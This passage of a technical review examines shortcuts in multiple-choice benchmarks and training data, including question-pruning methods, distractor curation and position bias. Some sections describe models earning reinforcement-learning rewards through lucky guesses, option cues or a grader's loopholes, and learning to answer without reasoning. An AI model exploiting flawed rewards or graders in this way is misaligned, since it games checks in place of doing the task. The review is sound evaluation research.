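1. Score every question by how easily a model answers it without the stem, or without the image it is supposed to need.
2. Delete the questions with the highest scores.
3. Retrain the scorer on the remaining questions and score them again.
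4. Stop when no question scores above a chosen threshold, or after a fixed number of deletions.

The third step matters because deleting questions can create a new pattern. Suppose that out of 100 counting questions, the correct answer is "2" for 50, "3" for 30 and "4" for 20. A model that always answers "2" scores 50%. If the designer deletes 30 of the questions answered by "2", that model scores only 29% on the remaining 70, but a model that always answers "3" now scores 43%.

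A scorer given only the options finds questions whose options give away the answer. For benchmarks with images or videos, researchers usually give the scorer the stem as well, so it also finds questions that can be answered without the image or video.

### Adversarial filtering

Designers first used such loops to choose distractors. For SWAG (2018) and its successor HellaSwag (2019), the designers used text generators to write wrong endings for each item, then replaced those that classifiers could easily reject. The final endings still contained cues, which Chandak and colleagues' classifier later used.

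A later method called AFLite deletes whole questions. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then each train on a random part of the dataset and predict the answers to the rest. AFLite deletes the questions that most classifiers get right, and repeats the process until a round finds few more to delete. The classifiers usually see the complete question, so AFLite removes questions that are easy for any reason, including ones a model answers by the intended reasoning.

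Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried AFLite on four datasets with 18 language models as the filter. Stronger filters generally left harder questions. On one inference dataset with three possible labels, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The filtered sets were especially hard for models built on the same base as the filter, and the ranking of the other models changed with the choice of filter. Filtering also left a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. The effects were milder on the two multiple-choice datasets, where stronger models still tended to rank higher.

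### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, target shortcuts more directly by hiding the image or video from the scorer. Their Test-set Stress-Test uses the benchmark's own questions as training data:

1. Split the questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the stems, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
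3. Give it the fifth part and record the probability it assigns to each correct option. This is the question's bias score.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn as the fifth.

The model therefore never scores a question it trained on. Even where a separate training set exists, it would be less useful because it can lack patterns found only in the released questions. The whole procedure took 36 minutes on one processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

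The average bias score shows how much of the benchmark a model can answer from text alone. The same model's score before fine-tuning shows how much it could already answer, and the difference between the two scores shows how much it learned from the other questions. The last column of the table gives GPT-4o's accuracy without the image, which isn't directly comparable with the average probabilities in the other columns.

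| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Change (points) | GPT-4o, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice part | 25.5% | 39.1% | +13.6 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 | not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 | 52.3% |

VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding of rooms shown in videos, and CV-Bench asks similar questions about images. Both use questions generated from templates, which leaves regularities in the answers. For example, 64 of CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer mention books, and books are the closer object in 60 of them. VSI-Bench also has questions with numerical answers, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". With the numerical questions included, training raised the model's score by 17.9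 points.

MMStar's designers had already filtered its questions to keep those that require images. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two would have looked equally sound in an ordinary test without images, and the difference between them appeared only after training.

As a second check, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It uses hand-chosen features, such as the type of object in the question and the average size of such objects in the training parts. It trains in seconds and shows which features it relied on. For questions about the size of an object, the average size for that type of object accounted for 97% of the feature importance. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size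 without the video. The designer can remove the dishwasher questions or find dishwashers that vary more in size.

Both scorers indicate that VSI-Bench leaks, but they selected mostly different questions to delete. Of the 200 questions that the language model selected, 68 were also among the 1,000 that the forest selected, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Part of the difference may be because the forest ranked questions by their bias scores, while the language model ranked them by how much training had raised those scores.

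### Iterative Bias Pruning

Iterative Bias Pruning uses these scores to delete questions. The designer sets the total number to delete, the number to delete in each round, and the bias score below which deletion stops.

Deleting questions that don't need the video should widen the gap between a model's scores with and without it. Brown and colleagues measured this gap for LLaVA-Video-7B, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. The model scored 57.1% with the video and 44.7% without, a gap of 12.4 points. They then compared each way of choosing which questions to delete with deleting the same number at random.

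| How the researchers chose questions | Share deleted | Gap | Gap after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Pruning within each question type, equal shares | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Pruning within each question type, unequal shares | 54.0% | 14.5–14.7 | 12.4 |
| Filters written by hand for each question type | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

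The automatic method widened the gap by about half as much as the handwritten filters, and only when it worked within question types and deleted more than half of the benchmark. The team used the handwritten filters to make the version it released, VSI-Bench-Debiased. On that version, the model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it.

Random deletion is a necessary control because it shows that the choice of questions, not just their smaller number, changed the gap. But deleting questions that the options answer had a large benefit for only two of seven models, the two that had scored highest without the video. For the others, the gap changed by −0.5 to 2.2 points. Deletion seems to matter mainly for models that have learned the benchmark's patterns. Fine-tuning on questions from the same templates makes models more likely to learn them.

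Designers of template-based benchmarks can also delete whole templates. In *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) removed templates from a benchmark about brain scans when one answer was correct more than 95% of the time, thinned out those between 70% and 95%, and balanced the remaining answers. Accuracy from text alone fell from over 80% to 44.6%, where chance is 39.5%. But on the public test questions, always giving each template's most common answer scores 49.4%, which is higher than the 47.5% that the best model they tested scored with the scans. The researchers balanced the answers across the whole benchmark, which probably left some imbalance in the test portion.

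### Questions that models answer from knowledge

By contrast, training Qwen2-7B on some questions from MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, barely helped it answer the rest. The gain was almost zero when measured by probability and 5.4 points when measured by accuracy. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models mostly answer these questions from what they learned before the test, though a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

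Pruning by learned patterns should therefore have little effect on MMMU, and that is what the researchers found. After they deleted the 100 questions whose scores had risen most with training, the gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, went from 6.7 to 7.5 points. That is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points they got from deleting 100 random questions a thousand times. This is weak evidence, because that model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, where there were patterns to remove.

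A designer can find questions that models can answer from knowledge by testing existing models without the images. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this with four open language models, including Llama 3 70B. Each model tried every MMMU question ten times and had to answer even if it objected that it needed the image. The researchers deleted a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times. One question shows a cartoon with a figure representing the Grange and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. Llama knew that the Grange was a farmers' organisation and chose "Western farmers" without seeing the cartoon, so the question is a reasonable test of history but not of whether a model can read a cartoon.

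Yue and colleagues drew 60 questions in each of 30 subjects from those that passed. They then raised the number of options from four to ten, and experts reviewing the questions removed another 70, leaving 1,730. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation set, 64.7% on the new selection with four options, and 54.0% with ten. Most of the drop therefore came with the extra options rather than the deletions.

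The extra options may also have undone some of the benefit. GPT-4o wrote the new distractors, Claude 3.5 filtered them and people reviewed them, yet Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached 51% on MMMU-Pro from the options alone. The Stress-Test had found little for a model to learn in the original MMMU. The two studies used different models and training methods, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that the new distractors share a recognisable style.

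The filter also works less well on newer models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro the four-option version of MMMU-Pro without the images. The models answered 45% to 50% of the questions correctly, although the designers had removed questions that models in 2024 could usually answer without the images. Newer models have more knowledge, and their training data may include the questions, which have been public since 2024.

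The wording of the test also affects which questions it identifies. GPT-5.1 did better when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without comment than when they told it the image was missing and asked for a best guess. It scored higher without the warning in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and lower in five. A filter that asks models to guess will therefore fail to identify some questions they can answer without the image.

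### Pruning by the options alone

Cao and colleagues built a filter that hides the stem too. It shuffles a question's options four times and asks a model for the answer each time. If the model picks the correct option at least T times, the filter flags the question.

They first tested whether the filter could detect contamination, using a model trained on 5,000 HellaSwag questions, with 5,000 MMLU questions as the clean set. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results and the binomial formula.

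| T | Contaminated questions flagged | Flags that were correct | Clean questions flagged | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.7% | 76.4% | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 76.6% | 83.0% | 16% | 5% |
| 4 | 58.3% | 92.1% | 5% | 0.4% |

The best competing method found 60% of the contaminated questions, and 52% of its flags were correct. But HellaSwag's style alone could have produced some of the filter's correct flags. Half of the questions were also contaminated, and if only 10% had been, about 26% of the filter's flags at T = 2 would have been correct.

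For pruning, the team chose T = 2, which gave the best balance between missed questions and false flags. They ran the filter with all 17 models and deleted the flagged questions. The models' average score on the full HellaSwag questions then fell by 22.8 points. Qwen2-72B lost 31.2 points on HellaSwag, 12.5 on MMLU and 3.2 on ARC. LLaMA-2 7B fell from 42.6% to 25.0% on MMLU, which is the chance level. So little of C-Eval remained that the team left it out.

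These drops are hard to interpret, because Cao and colleagues did not compare them with another way of removing easy questions, and the threshold for flagging a question is low. Random guessing would flag 26% of sound four-option questions. If a flag from any one model is enough for deletion, 17 models guessing independently would delete over 99% of a benchmark even if none of its options gave away the answer. Real models make similar choices to one another, so they would delete fewer questions, but many of those deleted may still have been sound.

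A stricter filter deletes a question only if several models answer it correctly from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied one to WMDP-Bio, a four-option test that researchers use to check whether safeguards have removed hazardous biological knowledge from a model. The paper reports that always picking the longest option scores 46%, so a model could score well above chance without that knowledge. Three language models scored between 50.1% and 54.7% from the options alone. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%), and deleting these left 868. One of the three models had a reported training cutoff before the benchmark's release, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain most of the deletions.

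The next table shows how often each rule would delete a sound four-option question by luck if the models guessed independently every time. The second rule, from Asadi and colleagues, deletes any question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image.

| Rule for deletion | Sound questions deleted by luck |
|---|---|
| One model is right once | 25% |
| Any of three models is right once | 58% |
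| One model is right in at least two of four shuffles | 26% |
| All of three models are right once | 1.6% |
| Three of four models are each right more than five times in ten | below 0.01% |

Repetition helps only if the model's guesses vary. If each of MMMU-Pro's four filter models had repeated the same blind guess ten times, the last figure would be about 5%. The shuffling in Cao's filter prevents such repeated guesses only when a model guesses by letter.

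### What question deletion costs

Deletion selects against the models used as filters. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both as filters and as the models to compare, and deleted about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images shown fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. The remaining questions were ones it had answered incorrectly from the text alone, so any reliance on the text would lower its score.

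If a model was not used for filtering, the benchmark would still contain the questions that only that model can answer without the image, which gives the model an advantage. The researchers therefore warn against comparing its score with those of the filter models. This is a serious limitation for a public benchmark, which has to rank models that did not exist when its designers filtered it.

Rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues see as a sign that shortcuts had inflated the original rankings. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8.0 points before the deletions and trailed it by 1.1 after, a gap of about five of the 428 remaining questions. The new order could easily be due to chance, though the loss of the eight-point lead probably isn't. On the other benchmark, a medical exam, the two models were 0.4 points apart before the deletions and 2.0 after,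 too close to rank either time.

Deletion also removes easy but valid questions, so scores can fall even if no model was using a shortcut. Suppose a four-option benchmark has 400 easy and 600 hard questions, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for a total of 66%. Without the stem, it works out 250 of the easy questions from its knowledge of the subject and guesses 150 of the hard ones correctly. The designer deletes these 400, leaving 150 easy and 450 hard questions. If the model still answers 90% and 50% of them, its score is now

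(135 + 225)/600 = 60%.

The six-point drop comes entirely from the change in difficulty.

The WMDP questions suggest that this happens in practice. *Deep Ignorance* compared a model trained on ordinary data with one trained after documents related to the tested topics were removed. On the deleted questions, the first model's accuracy was 73.3% and the second's was 49.1%. On the kept questions, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. On the normalised scale, the second model scored about half as much as the first on both sets. The deleted questions thus reflected a real difference in knowledge about as well as the others did, even though models could answer them from the options. A rule like the one in BenchMarker deletes fewer such questions, because Balepur and colleagues keep a question if the models could also infer what it asked.

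A smaller benchmark gives less precise scores. At 60% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.0 points with 1,000 questions and ±3.9 with 600. Cutting MMMU-Pro from 1,730 questions to 428 doubles the interval's width. A designer may then be unable to tell whether deleting questions changed the order of two models.

Finally, deletion can change what the benchmark tests. VSI-Bench-Debiased omits 85.7% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released it as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement. Deleting the same share of every question type avoids this, but it widened the gap less than the handwritten filters did. Another option is to score each type separately and weight the results by each type's share of the original benchmark, but this works poorly when few questions of a type remain. With only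 54 medium-difficulty direction questions left, an accuracy of 50% on them would have a margin of error of 13 points either way.

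## Shuffling and deleting options in training data

Shortcuts in the options inflate scores in a benchmark, but in training data they can do more lasting harm by teaching a model to rely on them. Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to a question, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes responses with correct answers more likely. Multiple-choice questions suit this method because a program can easily check a letter. But the program doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution.

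*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that such rewards teach models to guess an answer and then verify it, because guessing always earns more reward than giving up. It notes that nobody has yet confirmed this with a controlled training experiment. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, by Guo, Ge and colleagues, comes closer to such an experiment for multiple-choice questions. They varied only the distractors in the training questions and kept the stems and correct answers fixed.

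### How flawed reasoning earns a reward

Guo and colleagues call a reward spurious when the model picks the correct option after flawed reasoning. They write the probability of a correct pick in that case as

P(correct | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining term, s, is the model's tendency to favour the correct option for some other reason despite its flawed reasoning. Weak distractors raise s because the model can easily eliminate them. A cue such as length would raise it too.

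If λ is 0.5, s is 0.4 and there are four options, the probability is 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers it to 0.25. Keeping four options but improving the distractors until s is 0.1 lowers it to 0.175.

The two terms should also affect training differently. Random guesses mostly add noise because they succeed and fail by chance. Using a cue that works on most questions is rewarded more often than random guessing, so training should strengthen the model's reliance on it.

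To measure spurious rewards, the researchers had DeepSeek V3.1 judge the reasoning in responses from Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and people checked its judgements. Going from two options to ten cut the rate of spurious rewards from 24.1% to 9.5%. If the extra options had changed only the odds of a lucky guess, then under the formula, s would account for about 5.9 of the remaining 9.5 points, which adding more options would not remove.

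### Training with one distractor

Guo and colleagues next tested which distractors matter in training. They took 8,004 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and deleted all but one distractor from each. They trained models on these two-option questions and tested the models on 1,413 other questions that kept all ten options.

A model answered each question eight times, and the distractors were ranked by strength, meaning the share of the model's wrong answers that went to each one. Because each question had nine distractors, the weakest was always one the model had never chosen.

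| Distractor kept in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest for DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.13% | 46.41% |
| Strongest for the model itself | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| All nine | 58.61% | 50.07% |

Keeping the weakest distractor clearly lowered accuracy, by 3.1 points for Llama and 6.8 points for Qwen compared with keeping a random one. The benefit of keeping the strongest is much less certain, because it raised accuracy over a random distractor by only 0.8 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen, while the margin of error for a single score on 1,413 questions is about 2.6 points. Keeping the strongest also recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy that the models lost by training on two options instead of ten.

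The training method helps explain why weak distractors harm training so much. It compares eight responses to the same question and reinforces those that did better than the others. If all eight are correct, the model learns nothing from that question. With the weakest distractors, the share of such questions rose quickly. The responses also became shorter, which the researchers interpret as the model skipping detailed reasoning. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier medical project, Med-RLVR, in which models also learned to answer without reasoning.

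Deleting distractors that few test-takers chose does little harm to a finished exam, but this experiment deleted the ones that had fooled the model. A training set built from easily rejected options has the same problem.

### Different numbers of options in training and testing

Models trained on two-option questions also did badly on the ten-option test because the number of options had changed. Guo and colleagues trained and tested models with various numbers of options, and the table shows the extremes.

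| Model | Options in training | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Untrained | 81.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 86.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 83.8% | 67.9% |

Each model did better on the test that matched its training. Training on two-option questions raised Qwen2.5 14B's score by 4.2 points on two-option questions, but by almost nothing on ten-option questions.

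One cause was a position bias that the models learned from questions cut down to two options. After training on these questions, Llama and Qwen chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the correct answers were spread evenly over all ten letters. The untrained models had a weaker bias, and the models trained on all ten options chose almost evenly.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was training on an equal mix of questions with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options. Llama trained this way averaged 66.02% across the five test formats, almost the same as with the best single number of options (66.06%). Qwen2-7B scored 58.76% with the mix and 59.20% with the best single number.

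They also had Llama and Qwen each write new distractors to bring two-option questions back to ten. This raised Llama's score on the ten-option test from 52.44% to 56.12% and Qwen's from 46.66% to 50.71%. Distractors from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B worked about equally well. With the original distractors, Llama scored higher, at 58.61%, and Qwen slightly lower, at 50.07%.

### Iterative Distractor Curation

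Guo and colleagues then developed a method for improving the distractors without changing their number. Iterative Distractor Curation works as follows:

1. The model due for training answers a question several times, and the program keeps the distractors that it chose at least once.
2. If there are too few of these, another model writes new candidates. The program keeps any that the first model chooses.
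3. Once there are enough, the writer proposes a replacement for the weakest distractor. The program makes the swap only if the new one is stronger.
4. After seven rounds, the program selects the version with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one that the model answers correctly least often.

A separate check rejects any candidate that means the same as the correct answer.

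The researchers applied this to MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, with Qwen2.5 32B as the writer. The table gives the average accuracy on five medical benchmarks after training, and includes three ways of turning the questions into open-ended ones.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
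| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten as open questions by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Iterative Distractor Curation | 42.62% | 51.90% |

With the method, Qwen scored 1.7 points higher and Llama 2.5 points higher than after training on the original questions. The paper's headline gains of about 3.2 points are over the untrained models, so they include the benefit of ordinary training.

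It is unclear whether repeated runs confirm the smaller gains. The researchers trained with three random seeds and report average scores of 39.33% and 48.59% for the original questions. These nearly match the main results for the untrained models, rather than those for models trained on the original questions, so the repeated runs may show only that the method is better than no training. In an experiment on law questions with Qwen2.5 14B, the gain over the original questions was 2.7 points, but the test set had only about 100 questions.

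The model being trained can also write its own distractors. Qwen then averaged 42.39% and Llama 52.49%, about the same as when the larger model wrote them. The whole procedure took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

The main danger is that a new distractor is also correct. The method looks for options that the model chooses, and a model that does well on the subject will often choose a second correct answer. Training would then penalize the model for a correct answer. In 5,000 MedQA questions, the check caught 652 such candidates, affecting 222 questions (4.4%). One was "thiamine" where the correct answer was "vitamin B1".

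The check probably misses others, because its instructions are to reject a candidate only if it means exactly the same as the correct answer. If the correct answer were "bacterial pneumonia", the candidate "pneumonia" would pass, although it might also be correct.

The strength estimates may also be unreliable. In one example the researchers print in full, the model initially answered a question about heart murmurs correctly every time. After several rounds of replacement, the three supposedly new distractors were identical to the original ones, but the program now rated them effective. This could be an error in the write-up, or a few sampled answers may not be enough to measure a distractor's strength.

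New distractors may also share a style that gives them away. The writer is told to match the correct answer in form and style, but in the surgical-video experiments by Perez and colleagues, a fine-tuned model learned to recognise such imitations. Reinforcement learning would also reward a model for learning to recognise them. The accuracies in the table cannot rule this out, and a choices-only test of the trained models would be more informative.

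### Converting training questions to open ones

Many developers avoid the problem by removing the options. In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's team converted multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones so that the model could not guess. *FEVO* (2025) describes the same practice for financial questions. Its pipeline also made several open questions from a single item, each built around a different option.

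Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on a mixture of open and multiple-choice questions, then repeated the training with the options removed. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 55.66% to 56.87%. They suggest that removing the options stopped the model from earning rewards by guessing.

This explanation is plausible, but more than half of the gain came from the two mathematics benchmarks, which have no answer options. Open training questions resemble those benchmarks more closely than multiple-choice questions do, and this similarity could also explain the improvement there. It cannot explain the smaller gain on the other benchmarks, from 50.52% to 51.30%, since most of them are multiple-choice.

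In Guo and colleagues' comparison, conversion raised Llama's score by 1.0 to 1.5 points over the original questions but did not improve Qwen's. They object that conversion discards the distractors, which could teach a model to reject specific misconceptions. Their own method beat all three kinds of conversion on average, but four of the five benchmarks were multiple-choice, which favours a model trained with options. On PubMedQA, the short-answer benchmark, their method beat the best conversion for Qwen (74.0% against 72.9%) but not for Llama (77.6% against 78.8%).

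Conversion also makes the grader more important. Akter and colleagues gave a reward only for an exact match, so if the key was "Sky is blue", an answer that the sky is generally blue would get no reward. To reduce such errors, they discarded open questions whose answers were longer than ten words. ByteDance used a language model as the grader, but an early version graded inconsistently and had loopholes that a model in training could exploit. On 456 cases chosen because that version handled them unreliably, it was right 82.7% of the time, while a version that reasoned before giving its verdict was right 99.3%.

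Some developers instead add options to open-ended prompts. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns these prompts into two-option questions by pairing a response that people preferred with one they rejected. This lets a program check the answer even when no single correct response exists. But a random guess earns a reward half the time, and if the preferred responses tend to be longer, for instance, a model could learn to choose the longer one.

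Developers can also delete whole questions from training data. Akter and colleagues removed those that Qwen2.5 7B already answered correctly, then trained Qwen2.5 32B on the rest. Its average score rose from 65.84% to 67.99%. Like AFLite, this filter must have removed sound but easy questions. That matters less in training than in a benchmark, because a model learns little from questions it always answers correctly.

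### Planting and removing a position bias

Shuffling the options of training questions should keep a model from learning that correct answers tend to be in a certain position. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* how readily a model can learn this. They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions with about 75% of the correct answers placed at C, then tested it on questions with the correct answers spread evenly. The model learned from worked examples, not rewards, through a method called COCONUT, in which it reasons in its internal numerical states instead of in words.

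About 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the unaltered questions. If a model guesses by letter whenever it does not know the answer, and the test's correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, then C makes up the same share of its wrong answers as of its guesses. By this estimate, about 70% of the model's guesses were C, close to the 75% that the researchers had planted.

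Accuracy fell only slightly, as expected on a test whose correct answers are evenly spread, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the bias.

Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning in internal states encourages shortcuts. The MMLU experiment cannot show this, because it had no comparison model trained on the same biased questions while reasoning in words. Zhang and colleagues also planted hints in passages before open questions. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, about 20% of the model's errors followed the hint after the first round of training, in which the model still reasoned in words. That share rose to nearly 100% once internal reasoning began, but by then the model had also trained more on the hints.

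*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, reports that three models did worse when the options were randomly reordered. The paper suggests that the models had learned position habits from training data with a fixed order, but leaves open whether training on shuffled options would help. The most direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026). Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on MMLU questions with the options in five orders (the four rotations and the reverse of the original).

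The simpler version treated each order as a separate question. The other compared all 40 responses to a question, eight for each order, and gave an extra reward for choosing the most common answer among them. The researchers then tested the models on all 24 orders. The table shows the average share of orders in which a model gave its most common answer.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Trained on shuffled orders | With the consistency method |
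|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 40.0% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 48.2% | 63.2% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, ARC | 94.7% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, TinyMMLU | 79.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the simpler version, but shuffling may not have caused all of it. Zheng and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train a model on questions with the options in a fixed order. That training might also have made the answers more consistent, since a model that knows the answer tends to choose it whatever order the options are in. Llama's accuracy on ARC, for example, rose from 73.0% to 89.0% with the simpler version.

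The robustness gained from training also carried over only partly to other formats. After training with the consistency method, Llama scored 89.3% on ARC when the letters stayed in their usual order, but 80.7% when the letters were moved and the options stayed in place.

The extra reward for consistency can cancel the reward for correctness. A response earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. It earns another point for matching the most common choice and loses one for departing from it. If most responses agree on a wrong answer, each of them scores −1 + 1 = 0, and a correct response scores 1 − 1 = 0. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, the rewards are then equal, so training doesn't favor the correct response. A model that always picks the longest option would also receive the full consistency reward.

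## Checking whether a repair removed the shortcut or moved it

A repair can remove the cue it targeted and still leave the options revealing as much about the correct answer as before. The designer therefore has to test the repaired benchmark again, and a weak test can make a failed repair look successful.

### Four checks

1. Train a new choices-only classifier on the repaired questions and test it on repaired questions it has not seen. Compare its normalised score with that of a classifier trained the same way on the original benchmark.
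2. Check that every question still has exactly one correct answer.
3. Run several models on the full questions in both versions and compare the rankings.
4. If the repair deleted questions, delete the same number at random from the original and repeat the other checks on what is left.

The first check needs a new classifier. The deletions were chosen to make the filter fail, so the filter's score falls even if other models can still find the answers in the options.

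The second check matters because models lose points for choosing distractors that are also correct, and the lower score can make a repair look successful. Questions with several correct answers are acceptable only if the scoring allows for them. *MMLU-Pro+* (2024), a revision of MMLU-Pro, deliberately adds questions with two correct answers and measures how often models identify the correct pair.

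For the third check, a common measure of how much a ranking changed is Spearman's ρ,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the number of places each one moved. It is 1 if no model moved and −1 if the order reversed. In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models on questions from 12 benchmarks, then removed every question that broke at least two of their 19 writing rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth, and four other models moved one place each. The squares add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/990 ≈ 0.93.

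That figure is hard to interpret without the fourth check, because any smaller set of questions gives a noisier ranking. When the researchers instead kept the same number of questions at random, repeating the draw 100 times, ρ was 0.99. Removing the flawed questions therefore changed the ranking more than removing random ones did.

The random subset should also have the same mix of questions as the repaired benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.5% on all the questions, 96.1% on those that passed the filter and 90.9% on the random subsets. It would have scored about 86.5% on an ordinary random subset, so the researchers presumably drew the same number of questions from each benchmark as had passed the filter. If so, 4.4 points of the 9.6-point gain came from the different mix of benchmarks, not from removing questions with writing flaws.

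### GoldenSwag

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found that models gave the same answer to 68% of HellaSwag questions, on average, whether or not they saw the stem. To repair the benchmark, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label flaws in its 10,042 public validation questions. They then created GoldenSwag by deleting questions in the following order.

| Reason for deletion | Deleted | Left |
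|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 6 | 10,036 |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical stem | 4,064 | 5,972 |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical correct answer | 191 | 5,781 |
| Ungrammatical distractor | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Wrong answer key, or no sensible option | 112 | 3,694 |
| More than one correct answer | 583 | 3,111 |
| Differences in option length | 510 | 2,601 |
| At least seven of ten models correct without the stem | 1,076 | 1,525 |

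When Chizhov and colleagues tested models on the repaired questions with the stems removed, the smaller models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This made the repair look successful, but those models were among the ten used to select the questions for the last deletion.

Without the stem, the ten models averaged about 47% across all of HellaSwag. Based on the published counts, they averaged about 19% on the questions that fewer than seven of them got right. The last filter's deletions alone would therefore have pushed these models below chance on average, whatever cues remained in the options.

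A classifier that Chandak and colleagues newly trained on the options alone gave the opposite result, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag (0.91 and 0.83 on the normalised scale). The margin of error for the GoldenSwag score is below two percentage points, even if they tested the classifier on only half of GoldenSwag's 1,525 questions.

The deletions could have raised the score without making any question easier to guess, because they changed the mix of questions. HellaSwag took about two thirds of its questions from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and the rest from descriptions of videos. In GoldenSwag, 98.2% come from WikiHow. A classifier that scored 93% on the WikiHow questions and 74% on the others would score 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, even though no question had changed. Chizhov and colleagues found that models lost less accuracy on the WikiHow questions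 when the stem was removed, so the change of mix probably explains some of the rise. Testing a classifier on randomly chosen WikiHow questions would show how much, but GoldenSwag's options alone are still enough to answer nearly all its questions.

The filters also left obvious cues in place. They removed questions with ungrammatical distractors but not those with nonsensical ones, which Claude had found in 84.5% of HellaSwag questions. A model can reject a nonsensical ending without knowing how the text began. All the distractors still came from a 2018 language model, while people had written the correct answers.

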